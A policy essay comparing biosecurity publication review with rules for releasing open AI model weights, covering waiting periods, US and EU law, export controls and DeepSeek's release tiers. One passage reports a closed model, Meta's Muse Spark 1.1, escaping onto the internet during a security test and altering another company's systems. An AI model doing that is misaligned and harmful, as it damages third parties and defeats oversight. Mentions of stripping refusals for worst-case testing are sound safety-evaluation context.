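Many scientists thought the reviews were harmful as well as badly run. Scientists publish methods so that others can check and build on a result, and removing the methods makes both harder. With H5N1, health officials in affected countries might also have missed information that could help them recognise a dangerous strain. Dutch researchers complained of censorship and a threat to academic freedom.

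Researchers also object that no one can reliably predict what an experiment will find, since otherwise there would be no reason to do it. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, argued in 2014 that this unpredictability made it hard to weigh risks against benefits accurately, and that scientists could study dangerous pathogens safely. Epstein replies that any rule meant to prevent harm has to rely on what experts reasonably expect, because waiting for the result defeats the purpose.

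Vague rules can also discourage useful, low-risk research. Critics of the 2025 suspensions point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the 2026 policy could weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to frighten people away from infectious-disease research in general.

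Some supporters of stricter oversight share part of this concern, including Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for it. He says the policy could turn out too strict or too lax in practice. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also reports fears that the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules.

Critics also object that withholding a paper may not work. A foreign journal could accept a paper that American journals refuse, and an author can post it online without a journal. The two H5N1 teams had also reached similar results independently, which suggests that others could have done so too. This objection is stronger against withholding a single finished paper than against review in general, since a funder that declines to pay for an experiment may prevent or at least delay the result.

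The published record doesn't show how much harm the reviews prevented. The famous disputes all ended in publication, but nobody can count the papers that cautious authors never submitted or the experiments that funders quietly changed.

### Does disclosure help attackers or defenders?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare such cases. Publishing research can help people misuse a technology and also help others protect against misuse. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Defenders gain more if publication leads more people to work on the problem, and if a good solution exists and can spread quickly.

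These conditions often favour disclosing software flaws. A company can write a fix and send it to millions of computers, and public pressure may make it act sooner. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing soon after the staged release of GPT-2, warned that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion from computer security without showing that it held for AI.

The milk study resembled the disclosure of a software flaw in some ways, since it identified weaknesses that a known industry could try to fix. The H5N1 case was harder because the defences were vaccines and surveillance, which take years to improve. Much of the NSABB's disagreement was about whether the findings would help surveillance. The majority expected that they would, while the dissenters thought surveillance was too weak to use them in time.

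Biologists can publish one paper and withhold another, but a developer who publishes a model's weights releases all of its abilities together. If a model helps with both hacking and biological weapons, the benefits to software security would have to outweigh both risks.

### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

A scientific paper describes how to do something, while a model's weights are a working tool. Even with the full methods, repeating the H5N1 experiments would have required considerable skill and a suitable laboratory. Someone who downloads a model that can carry out cyberattacks needs hardware but perhaps much less expertise. The difference is smaller for biology, where a model can explain a procedure and correct mistakes but the user still has to do the laboratory work.

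In one respect, the case for caution is stronger for weights than for papers. Editors can remove a paragraph from a paper and leave the conclusion intact, but nobody has an equally reliable way to remove a dangerous ability from finished weights.

Developers have an option between publishing and withholding that the NSABB lacked, because they can offer hosted access and later withdraw it. No system existed for restricting access to the H5N1 details, whereas AI companies already sell access to millions of customers. They can still face similar legal problems, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it could not separate foreign users from American ones. A developer that may want to limit access should therefore work out in advance how to verify users.

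Journal review gives biologists a shared checkpoint that AI developers lack. Most researchers want their work in a respected journal, and many editors have screened papers for weapons potential since 2003. In 2011 the government had to persuade only two journals to delay publication. An AI developer can upload weights to its own website or share them over BitTorrent without an editor's approval. Hugging Face could refuse to host a model, but the developer could still release it in other ways.

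Governments can also control biology research through public funding. Almost all the American rules since 2012 attach conditions to federal grants, and the government acknowledges that it would need further legislation to stop all privately funded work of the prohibited kinds. Private companies develop the leading AI models largely with their own and their investors' money, so a similar funding rule would not cover most of them.

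Delay also affects biology researchers and AI developers differently. The H5N1 findings were still useful after eight months, though the researchers could have lost some credit if rivals had published first. An open-weight model could lose its whole lead in that time, and much of it even in the 90 days that the 2026 biosecurity policy allows for review. Reviewing a model's planned training data and tests while the developer is still building it would avoid much of that delay.

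Worst-case fine-tuning is a closer parallel to the H5N1 experiments than an ordinary model release is. OpenAI made gpt-oss more dangerous to find out what misusers might produce, much as Fouchier and Kawaoka had altered a virus to make it more dangerous and find out what nature might produce. Both tests created something that needed protection from theft. OpenAI could publish its findings, including the altered model's scores, without publishing the weights, but outsiders could not fully check the results without repeating the work. Scientists raised the same objection to removing the methods from the H5N1 papers.

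## Which rules require notice or a waiting period before release?

Because the leading AI companies do not depend on federal grants, a rule for AI releases has to bind them directly. Governments have four kinds to choose from:

- **Publication**: the developer must publish a report about the model, usually by the day of release.
- **Notification**: the developer must tell an authority about the model. The authority learns of it but gains no power to stop it.
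- **Notification with a standstill period**: the developer must also wait for a set time, during which the authority can ask questions or go to court.
- **Approval**: the developer may not release the model until the authority agrees.

If a rule requires approval, a developer cannot release its model until the authority grants it. The other rules allow release even if the authority does nothing, though a standstill rule requires a waiting period first. As of December 2026, no general rule in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers to wait before publishing weights.

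| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Kind of rule | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework (US) | Operating, voluntary | Notification, with government access for up to 30 days | Reportedly exempt |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Publication, plus incident reports | Covered |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publication, plus incident reports | Covered |
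| AI Act (EU) | In force | Notification | Covered in full if the model poses "systemic risk" |
| Draft export list (China) | Proposed in October 2026 | Approval | Exempt once public, with simpler licences for open-source exports |

### The American order and its 30 days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government early access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners", who also get the model early.

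The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to those partners, not to the public. A developer could give the government access on 1 March, the partners on 31 March and everyone else on 1 April. The order sets no minimum time between the partner and public releases, so it does not guarantee defenders a head start.

The length was a compromise. A leaked draft had allowed up to 90 days and technology companies had asked for 14, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*.

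The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance before release. A developer breaks no rule by never contacting the government, and can still release its model before the 30 days are over if it does make contact. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

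In practice the scheme may be less voluntary than it looks. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points to events in June. Ten days after the order was signed, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

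The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often criticizes the president, but the sequence of events it describes is hard to dismiss. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products, so it waited about twelve days with no published deadline, test or right of appeal. Under a formal approval system, OpenAI would at least have known what it had to show.

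### Why the August framework leaves out open weights

The administration completed the framework on 1 August and previewed it to selected companies three days later. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended the briefings.

Sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) say that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, and that it does not clearly define either condition. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This exclusion may not last. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open models, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) says that a jump in an open model's abilities could bring it under review.

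The White House has not publicly explained the exclusion. Tech Brew suggests a likely reason is that a safety review means little if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. The independent researcher Burak Oktenli defends the exclusion more fully in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). Oktenli argues that people will fine-tune a published model and connect it to new tools, so a federal test could be out of date within days but still give users the impression that the government had approved the model. In Oktenli's view, mandatory testing would also favour large companies, which can absorb months of legal costs, and would slow American open models while Chinese ones continued to be released. Oktenli also cites the security benefits of open weights, such as letting a power company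 keep sensitive data on its own machines.

Another possible reason is that open models lag behind closed ones, a gap mentioned in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). By the time a developer publishes an open model, the NSA may already have tested a similar closed one.

The main objection is that the framework covers models that a developer could withdraw but not those it couldn't. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt version 1.2 from the tests version 1.1 would face just because anyone will be able to download it.

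Oktenli's point about stale tests is a strong objection to testing a model's refusals but a weaker one to testing its abilities. The results of worst-case fine-tuning should stay valid for longer than a few days, although better tools will gradually make them outdated. And if the safeguards won't survive publication, the government has more reason to learn beforehand what the model can do without them.

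The lag between open and closed models is a better argument, but it supports a lighter review rather than no review. The government could check whether a new open model can do anything that the models it has already tested could not. If not, the review could end within days.

Oktenli would rather focus testing on running systems, with their tools, permissions and network access. That makes sense for a bank or an agency installing an AI agent, but it would not help with a criminal's copy, because nobody will submit that copy for testing.

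The exemption could also affect what developers publish. Fortune (2026) reports a view that it may help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. A company could avoid review by publishing its weights, though few would release a leading model just to escape a voluntary test.

Separately, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment in September 2026 to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The commitment is "morally binding" but carries no legal penalty, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, so their auditors may see models that the framework leaves out.

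### State laws and the bills before Congress

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a report on each new model before or when they deploy it, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The law created a channel for reporting serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply, as TechBriefly (2025) reported.

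SB 53 covers open weights because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. But it lets the developer publish its report at the same time as the weights, when a reader who spots a mistake can no longer change the decision to release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped that ban and brought the law close to California's, though with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. Requiring developers to publish these frameworks is the easiest of the four instruments to agree on, partly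 because it doesn't block any release.

Three bills in Congress would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
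- Representative Lori Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

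The SAFE draft suits we
ight releases in one respect, because review could start before the company promises anyone a release date. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but an order issued after publication could stop only the developer's own service, not copies of the weights.

An approval rule also depends on the capacity of the body that runs it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) writes that a proposed requirement for developers to pass a test before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". Because there are roughly five leading laboratories, it thinks government testing might be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors. There would be more developers to test if the rule also covered everyone who publishes capable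 open weights.

American courts might also treat publishing weights as speech, which the First Amendment protects. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked the *Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A two-week waiting period would probably be easier to defend in court than an open-ended approval requirement, though both would restrain publication in advance.

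### Two weeks' notice in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the law's test for "systemic risk", or after the company learns that it will. The law presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

This deadline does not depend on the release date. A company that plans a large training run usually knows in advance that it will cross the threshold, so the Commission may hear about the model months before anyone can use it. A company that crosses the threshold unexpectedly, perhaps through extra training at the end, could publish the weights and notify the Commission a week later. Neither company has to wait for a reply before release. A company can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission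 can disagree.

The Act's open-source exemption is narrower than the American one. A company that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use or limits the number of users does not qualify. The exemption also does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers must test them, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

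Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Its signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report describing the model, its risks, its tests and why the company considers it acceptable to release. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but signatories can take up to 15 more business days if they have provided a shorter interim report and are acting in good faith. The delay matters less for a hosted model, which the company can still withdraw, than for open weights, where the full report could arrive three weeks after an irreversible release. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused to sign the code.

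The duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Commission is the sole enforcer of the rules on models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Once weights are published, a recall order could do little more than take down the official download page, but the prospect of a fine may still make a developer more careful before release.

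### Why export controls stop at publication

Export controls require approval, in the form of a licence, before an exporter sends a controlled item abroad or shares it with a foreign national at home. Khawam explains that the June order imposed this requirement on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that export controls suit defined uses, such as developing a weapon, but work badly for cutting off all foreigners from a running service. It asks the Commerce Department to publish its criteria for restricting a model.

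Open weights are an even worse fit, because American export rules generally do not cover technology that its owner has made freely available to the public. The H5N1 researchers lost the protection of a similar exemption when they agreed to limit who could read their papers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but these did not cover published weights either. The Trump administration dropped the controls four months later.

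The practical problem would remain even if Congress changed the law. Licensing works because an identifiable exporter has to ask permission before sending something. After publication, thousands of people hold the file, many of them abroad, and any of them can pass it on. Controls can therefore apply either to the developer before publication or to something users still need afterwards, such as specialised processors. Just Security argues more broadly that export controls still gain time in areas such as chip-making equipment, but can no longer determine who leads in AI when open models spread worldwide.

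American export law contains a small precedent for requiring only notice. Someone who publishes source code for certain non-standard encryption must email the Commerce Department and the NSA to say where the code is, but does not have to wait for an answer.

China is considering its own controls. In July 2026, Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was weighing export restrictions that would include open weights. On 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

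How this would work for a new model depends on how officials treat its first release. A model is not public until the developer publishes it, so the first upload might need a licence, even if only a simplified one. The controls would then apply before publication, the only time they could make a difference. If officials instead exempted any model that a company intended to publish, the controls would hardly affect open weights.

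Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the ministry announced the draft, so the proposal has not stopped open releases.

### How waiting periods work for mergers and new chemicals

Congress has twice created waiting periods for private decisions that are hard to reverse. Before 1976, antitrust officials often learned of a merger only after the companies had combined their staff, factories and accounts. Separating them again could take years. The Justice Department's 1957 suit to undo El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of another pipeline company lasted 17 years. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore required companies to notify the government of large mergers and wait before completing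 them.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before manufacturing a new chemical. Congress rewrote that part of the law in 2016.

| | Mergers | New chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | New chemicals since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic wait | 30 days for most deals | 90 days | 90 days |
| Extension | Until 30 days after the companies answer a request for more information | Up to 90 more days | Up to 90 more days |
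| If the authority is silent | The companies may merge | The company may start production | The company may not start |
| To stop the plan | The authority must persuade a court | The EPA issues an order, but must go to court if the company objects | The EPA can prohibit or restrict production |

In most years the antitrust agencies ask for more information about only 2% or 3% of the mergers reported to them. The rest go ahead after a month, or sooner if the agencies end the wait early. Companies that want to avoid a long investigation sometimes withdraw their notice and file it again, which gives officials another 30 days.

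The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Under the chemicals law, for 40 years a company could start production if the EPA let the 90-day deadline pass. Since 2016 the agency has had to reach a decision on each chemical first. If it misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting. Congress turned a standstill into an approval system while keeping the same deadline. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the EPA usually missed it.

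### What a waiting period for weights would need

A regulator's failure to respond is harder to deal with for weights than for mergers. Antitrust officials who miss a harmful merger can still sue afterwards, and a court can order the companies to split, though slowly. A regulator that overlooks a dangerous open model cannot undo its release. That favours requiring an answer before release, as the chemicals law does. But an open model may lose its lead during an extra six months of waiting, whereas a chemical will probably still be useful. An agency with too few staff could also block releases simply by not answering.

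A compromise would let the developer publish if the authority did not respond during the waiting period, but the authority could extend the wait once by asking specific questions. The extra time would start when the developer had answered them in full, as in merger review. The authority would therefore need a particular concern to extend the wait, and the developer could not use up the extra time by answering slowly.

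The standstill could also apply only to publishing the weights. Companies planning a merger may not combine their operations during the waiting period, because that step is hard to undo. Hosted access is easier to withdraw than published weights, so a developer could sell it during the standstill. Moonshot and Z.ai published the weights of their 2026 models 11 to 14 days after announcing them. A two-week standstill starting at the announcement would have delayed publication by at most three days.

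The law would need a clear test for who has to notify. Merger law uses the value of the deal, with a threshold of about $134 million in 2026. The AI Act and SB 53 use the amount of computation in training. Developers can calculate this in advance, but more efficient training methods could produce a dangerous model below any fixed threshold. The original FRONTIER Act used spending on AI research and development, which would spare smaller companies, as Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argued in a statement. But that test would miss a small team that makes someone else's model dangerous by fine-tuning it. Adding a test of what the model can do would catch more such cases, but developers would need to know in advance which results would require them to notify.

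Finally, the authority needs a way to act before the wait ends. It could ask a court to block the release, as antitrust agencies do with mergers. Without that power, it could still warn the makers of vulnerable software or try to persuade the developer. Two journals delayed the H5N1 papers when the government asked, but persuasion is likely to fail when a developer is confident and a rival is close behind.

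### Cost, leaks, secrecy and foreign releases

The first objection is cost. Suppose the standstill lasts 14 days and the authority extends it by 30 days for one model in twenty, so that the average wait is 15.5 days. In the earlier numerical example, the developer's own test let through dangerous models with an expected harm of 18. If a safe release lost 1 of its original 100 in value each week, the standstill would cost about 1.7 on average. It would be worthwhile if the government's review stopped more than about 9% of the dangerous models that the developer had missed. If a safe release instead lost all its value over five months, the review would have to stop about 43% of them, which is a lot to ask of an agency with less time and less knowledge of the model than the developer. (Both figures assume that the review never blocks a safe model.)

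A waiting period delays release less if it overlaps with the developer's own testing or with hosted access. British and American officials did some useful work in less than two weeks when they evaluated Kimi K3.

A government review also creates a new target for thieves. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers. The August framework would keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who uses them, according to Axios. If a developer is about to publish the weights anyway, a theft would usually only make them available sooner. A theft would do the most damage if the review was going to stop the model's release. Officials could reduce the risk by testing the model on the developer's machines, and the law could protect the developer's test results, as merger law protects the documents that companies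 file.

Secrecy about a model's dangers is easier to justify than secrecy about the rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. The administration had shown it to large companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. If it later extends the framework to open weights, these developers will be among those that have to follow it, even though they know the least about it.

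The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related problem that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluations and that another agency publish the criteria for trusted partners. An outside check would add time, though these centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

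The hardest objection to answer is that foreign developers may not observe a waiting period. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said that the American framework relies on companies wanting the government's favor, and that "China doesn't care about that". If only American developers had to wait, Chinese models could take their users in the meantime. The waiting period also wouldn't protect anyone from a model that a Chinese company had already published.

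A country can apply its rules to foreign companies that want its customers, as the EU does. MacCarthy would let companies into the American market only if they follow American safety rules, and would ban models that fail. He argues that a ban could reach platforms such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and compares sceptics to people who say that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. The comparison is only partly convincing, because guns, unlike model weights, cannot be copied for free. Like a takedown, a ban would deter businesses and casual users more than a foreign intelligence service. Brookings opposes banning Chinese open models altogether, arguing that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate.

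Agreement between governments would deal with foreign releases more directly. MacCarthy hoped that safety talks between the United States and China, due to begin in September 2026, would lead to joint controls on dangerous models. He noted that the two countries already cooperate against online scams. A shared waiting period would be a smaller request than a shared ban, but China would probably not delay its open models for a review that American open models do not face.

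## What should a release procedure contain?

Neither the United States nor Europe has a general waiting period before release, so developers rely on their own procedures in the last weeks. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published its procedure online in a 12-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. The company said it remained committed to open weights, but for the first time it also set out when it would not publish them.

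A day later the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which is based on copies readers had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal, and the policy may still change.

### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

DeepSeek requires separate approval for hosting a model and for releasing its weights. A model approved for the website and API can still be rejected for download.

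DeepSeek's testing covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that evaluators ask, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the planned release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, evaluators test the model again with the hosted service's filters switched off.

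A model's tendency to misbehave matters less when its weights are released, because anyone with a copy can train it to behave differently. Testing the model with its filters off still leaves its trained refusals in place. OpenAI trained the refusals out of gpt-oss before measuring what it could do, but news reports of DeepSeek's policy mention no such step. If DeepSeek skips it, its tests will understate what a determined misuser could do with the weights.

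DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted models of the day, and places it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the strongest open-weight model, but weaker than the leading hosted models | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards, completed tests without filters and committee approval |
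| L3 | At least as strong as the leading hosted models | Further risk analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

DeepSeek sets a model's tier separately for each kind of risk and ignores overall rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that is mediocre in most areas could therefore be rated L3 in biology.

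Earlier test results show how the tiers would work. Kimi K3 would have been L2 for hacking in July, because in the British and American tests it beat the best open-weight model but not the leading hosted models. DeepSeek's own V4 Pro would probably have been L1 in November, when Concordia AI found its dangerous abilities below those of the best open and closed models. Its weak resistance to jailbreaks would not have raised its tier, because the tiers are based on how a model's abilities compare with those of other models.

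The further analysis for L2 and L3 compares the model with five "red lines", levels of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. DeepSeek based these on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网, each red line depends on where people would use the model, who might misuse it and which abilities would make the harm possible. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek uses expert judgement to assess this, without fixed numerical limits.

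*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists five items that evaluators record for each possible harm: how severe it is, how likely it is, how uncertain they are and why, how much the model adds to the risk by itself, and how much it adds cumulatively. The cumulative entry could help with the problem of many small steps if DeepSeek finds a consistent way to calculate it.

Under L2, DeepSeek should also prefer safeguards that still work after publication, which favours filtering the training data over adding filters to the service. It should consider a staged release but does not have to use one.

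If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing an ability from finished weights is the least reliable of these options, and the modified model would need to be tested again.

When DeepSeek publishes a model, it will state in the model card which risks it assessed, summarise the results and give its reasons for publishing. Afterwards it will follow public reports and research about the model.

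### Other rules for choosing how open to be

Thinking Machines Lab, the publisher of Inkling, follows the rule of choosing the most open form of release that the evidence supports. A developer that kept a model hosted when the evidence supported publishing its weights would break this rule. DeepSeek's policy, by contrast, allows the company to publish weights under certain conditions but never requires it to. The Thinking Machines rule suits a company that values openness for its own sake, but people can disagree about how much evidence is enough.

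*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, also proposes tiers, but in theirs, how open a release can be depends on a rigorous risk assessment and on how much safety the developer has demonstrated. The difference from DeepSeek's tiers would matter most if someone had already published a dangerous model. A slightly weaker model would then qualify for DeepSeek's lightest procedure, although nobody had shown that either model was safe. Under *Beyond the Binary*, the weaker model's developer would still have to demonstrate its safety.

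OpenAI and Meta rely more on fixed descriptions of harm, such as the "High" and "Critical" levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework classes models as moderate, high or critical risk by how much they would help someone carry out a listed catastrophe. Meta would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to moderate, and it would stop developing a critical-risk one. Fixed descriptions do not loosen merely because rivals improve, although a clause on rivals' releases gives OpenAI some room to adjust its safeguards.

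Developers could combine any of these schemes with Zhang's taxonomy of threat actors, which profiles the likely misuser. DeepSeek's red lines already include the source of the threat, and such a profile would make it more exact. Developers could then replace "the threat is low" with a claim that an outside tester could check, such as "an amateur with a home computer and a free week gets no useful help."

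观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently said they would reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open weights. They will still need a procedure for deciding whether the reduction is large enough and survives fine-tuning.

### Commey's release memorandum

Commey proposes that developers write a release memorandum covering the groups the release would affect, the access each group would have with and without the release, the evidence for those estimates, and the events that would reopen the decision.

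The memorandum lists the downsides of withholding the model alongside those of releasing it. A committee that sees only a list of dangerous abilities has little reason to ask what a small security team will do without the model. The memorandum also makes weak arguments for release easier to spot, because a developer that writes "others will release something similar soon" has to say which model, which group could use it and when.

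DeepSeek's assessment also weighs the benefits of letting defenders run a model on their own machines, and its analysis of what a model adds to existing risk resembles Commey's comparison. But its tiers do not distinguish between criminals who can already get past a hosted model's filters and those who would need to download the weights, whereas Commey's memorandum would list the two groups separately.

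### Who can stop the release?

At DeepSeek, an ethics committee of at least seven people has to approve any L2 or L3 weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists the members' departments as management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations. The committee can also invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps the teams that test models separate from those that manage releases, but the committee includes product staff.

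Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions and since 2024 has been able to delay a launch. Meta's 2025 framework leaves the decision to senior managers, who hear from experts inside and outside the company. OpenAI's arrangement gives the most power to people outside management, but all three companies keep the final decision to themselves.

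The voting rule matters as much as the membership. If seven people decide by majority, four of them can outvote the only member who understands a worrying biology result. If release requires a unanimous vote, one anxious member can block a useful model permanently. A procedure could avoid both problems by letting the head of testing, or any one member, delay a release for a week or two, and requiring a majority to block it for longer.

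### Who has to prove what?

DeepSeek requires a stronger case for release at higher tiers. L1 weights need only the ordinary assessment. For L2, those who want to publish must also meet the extra conditions and get approval. L3 weights stay private unless the analysis shows a safety margin.

OpenAI treated doubt similarly when it slowed work on Astra. Meta would hold back a model it classed as high risk, so its decision on an unclear result depends on how it classes the model. Under the Thinking Machines rule, an unclear result would support a less open release for now, such as hosted access.

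Passing tests cannot prove that a model is safe, so it would be more reasonable to ask people who want to release it to complete the named tests, explain every unclear result and say why the remaining doubt is acceptable. People who want to withhold the model should have to justify their position too. They could name the harm they fear, who would cause it and what the model would let that person do that they could not do already. Otherwise, a vague worry could keep a good model from hospitals and small software firms indefinitely.

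### Are the thresholds fixed before the results?

DeepSeek fixed its categories in advance but not the scores that separate them. The models it compares against can also change during testing, as happened with gpt-oss. A model could be rated L2 when testing begins and L1 on release day because a rival has published a stronger model.

OpenAI set thresholds for gpt-oss beforehand but kept them private. Meta argued in its 2025 framework that the science of testing was not yet good enough to provide definitive numerical limits. That is a fair objection to basing the whole decision on one score, because a test may turn out to be faulty, or a model may reach the threshold by a trick that would be useless to an attacker.

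A developer could write down the numerical threshold it expects to use and still allow changes, as long as it records who made each change and why. It could also apply any looser threshold only to later models, so that nobody can loosen the threshold to get the current model released.

### What if the date arrives first, or the answer is no?

DeepSeek's L2 conditions imply that weights stay private if the tests without filters are unfinished or the committee has not approved the release. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, likewise expects the company to postpone a release and adjust the model if it falls short. But reports of the policy don't mention a rule for cases where the company has already announced a release date. Other developers have improvised, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

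The decision would be easier with a written rule that if a required test is unfinished, the weights stay private and the developer announces when it will decide next. A rule that the release goes ahead unless someone objects would reward a launch team for starting the hardest test late. But keeping the weights private by default could let slow testers hold up a safe model, so testers should have to explain any delay and give a date by which they expect a result.

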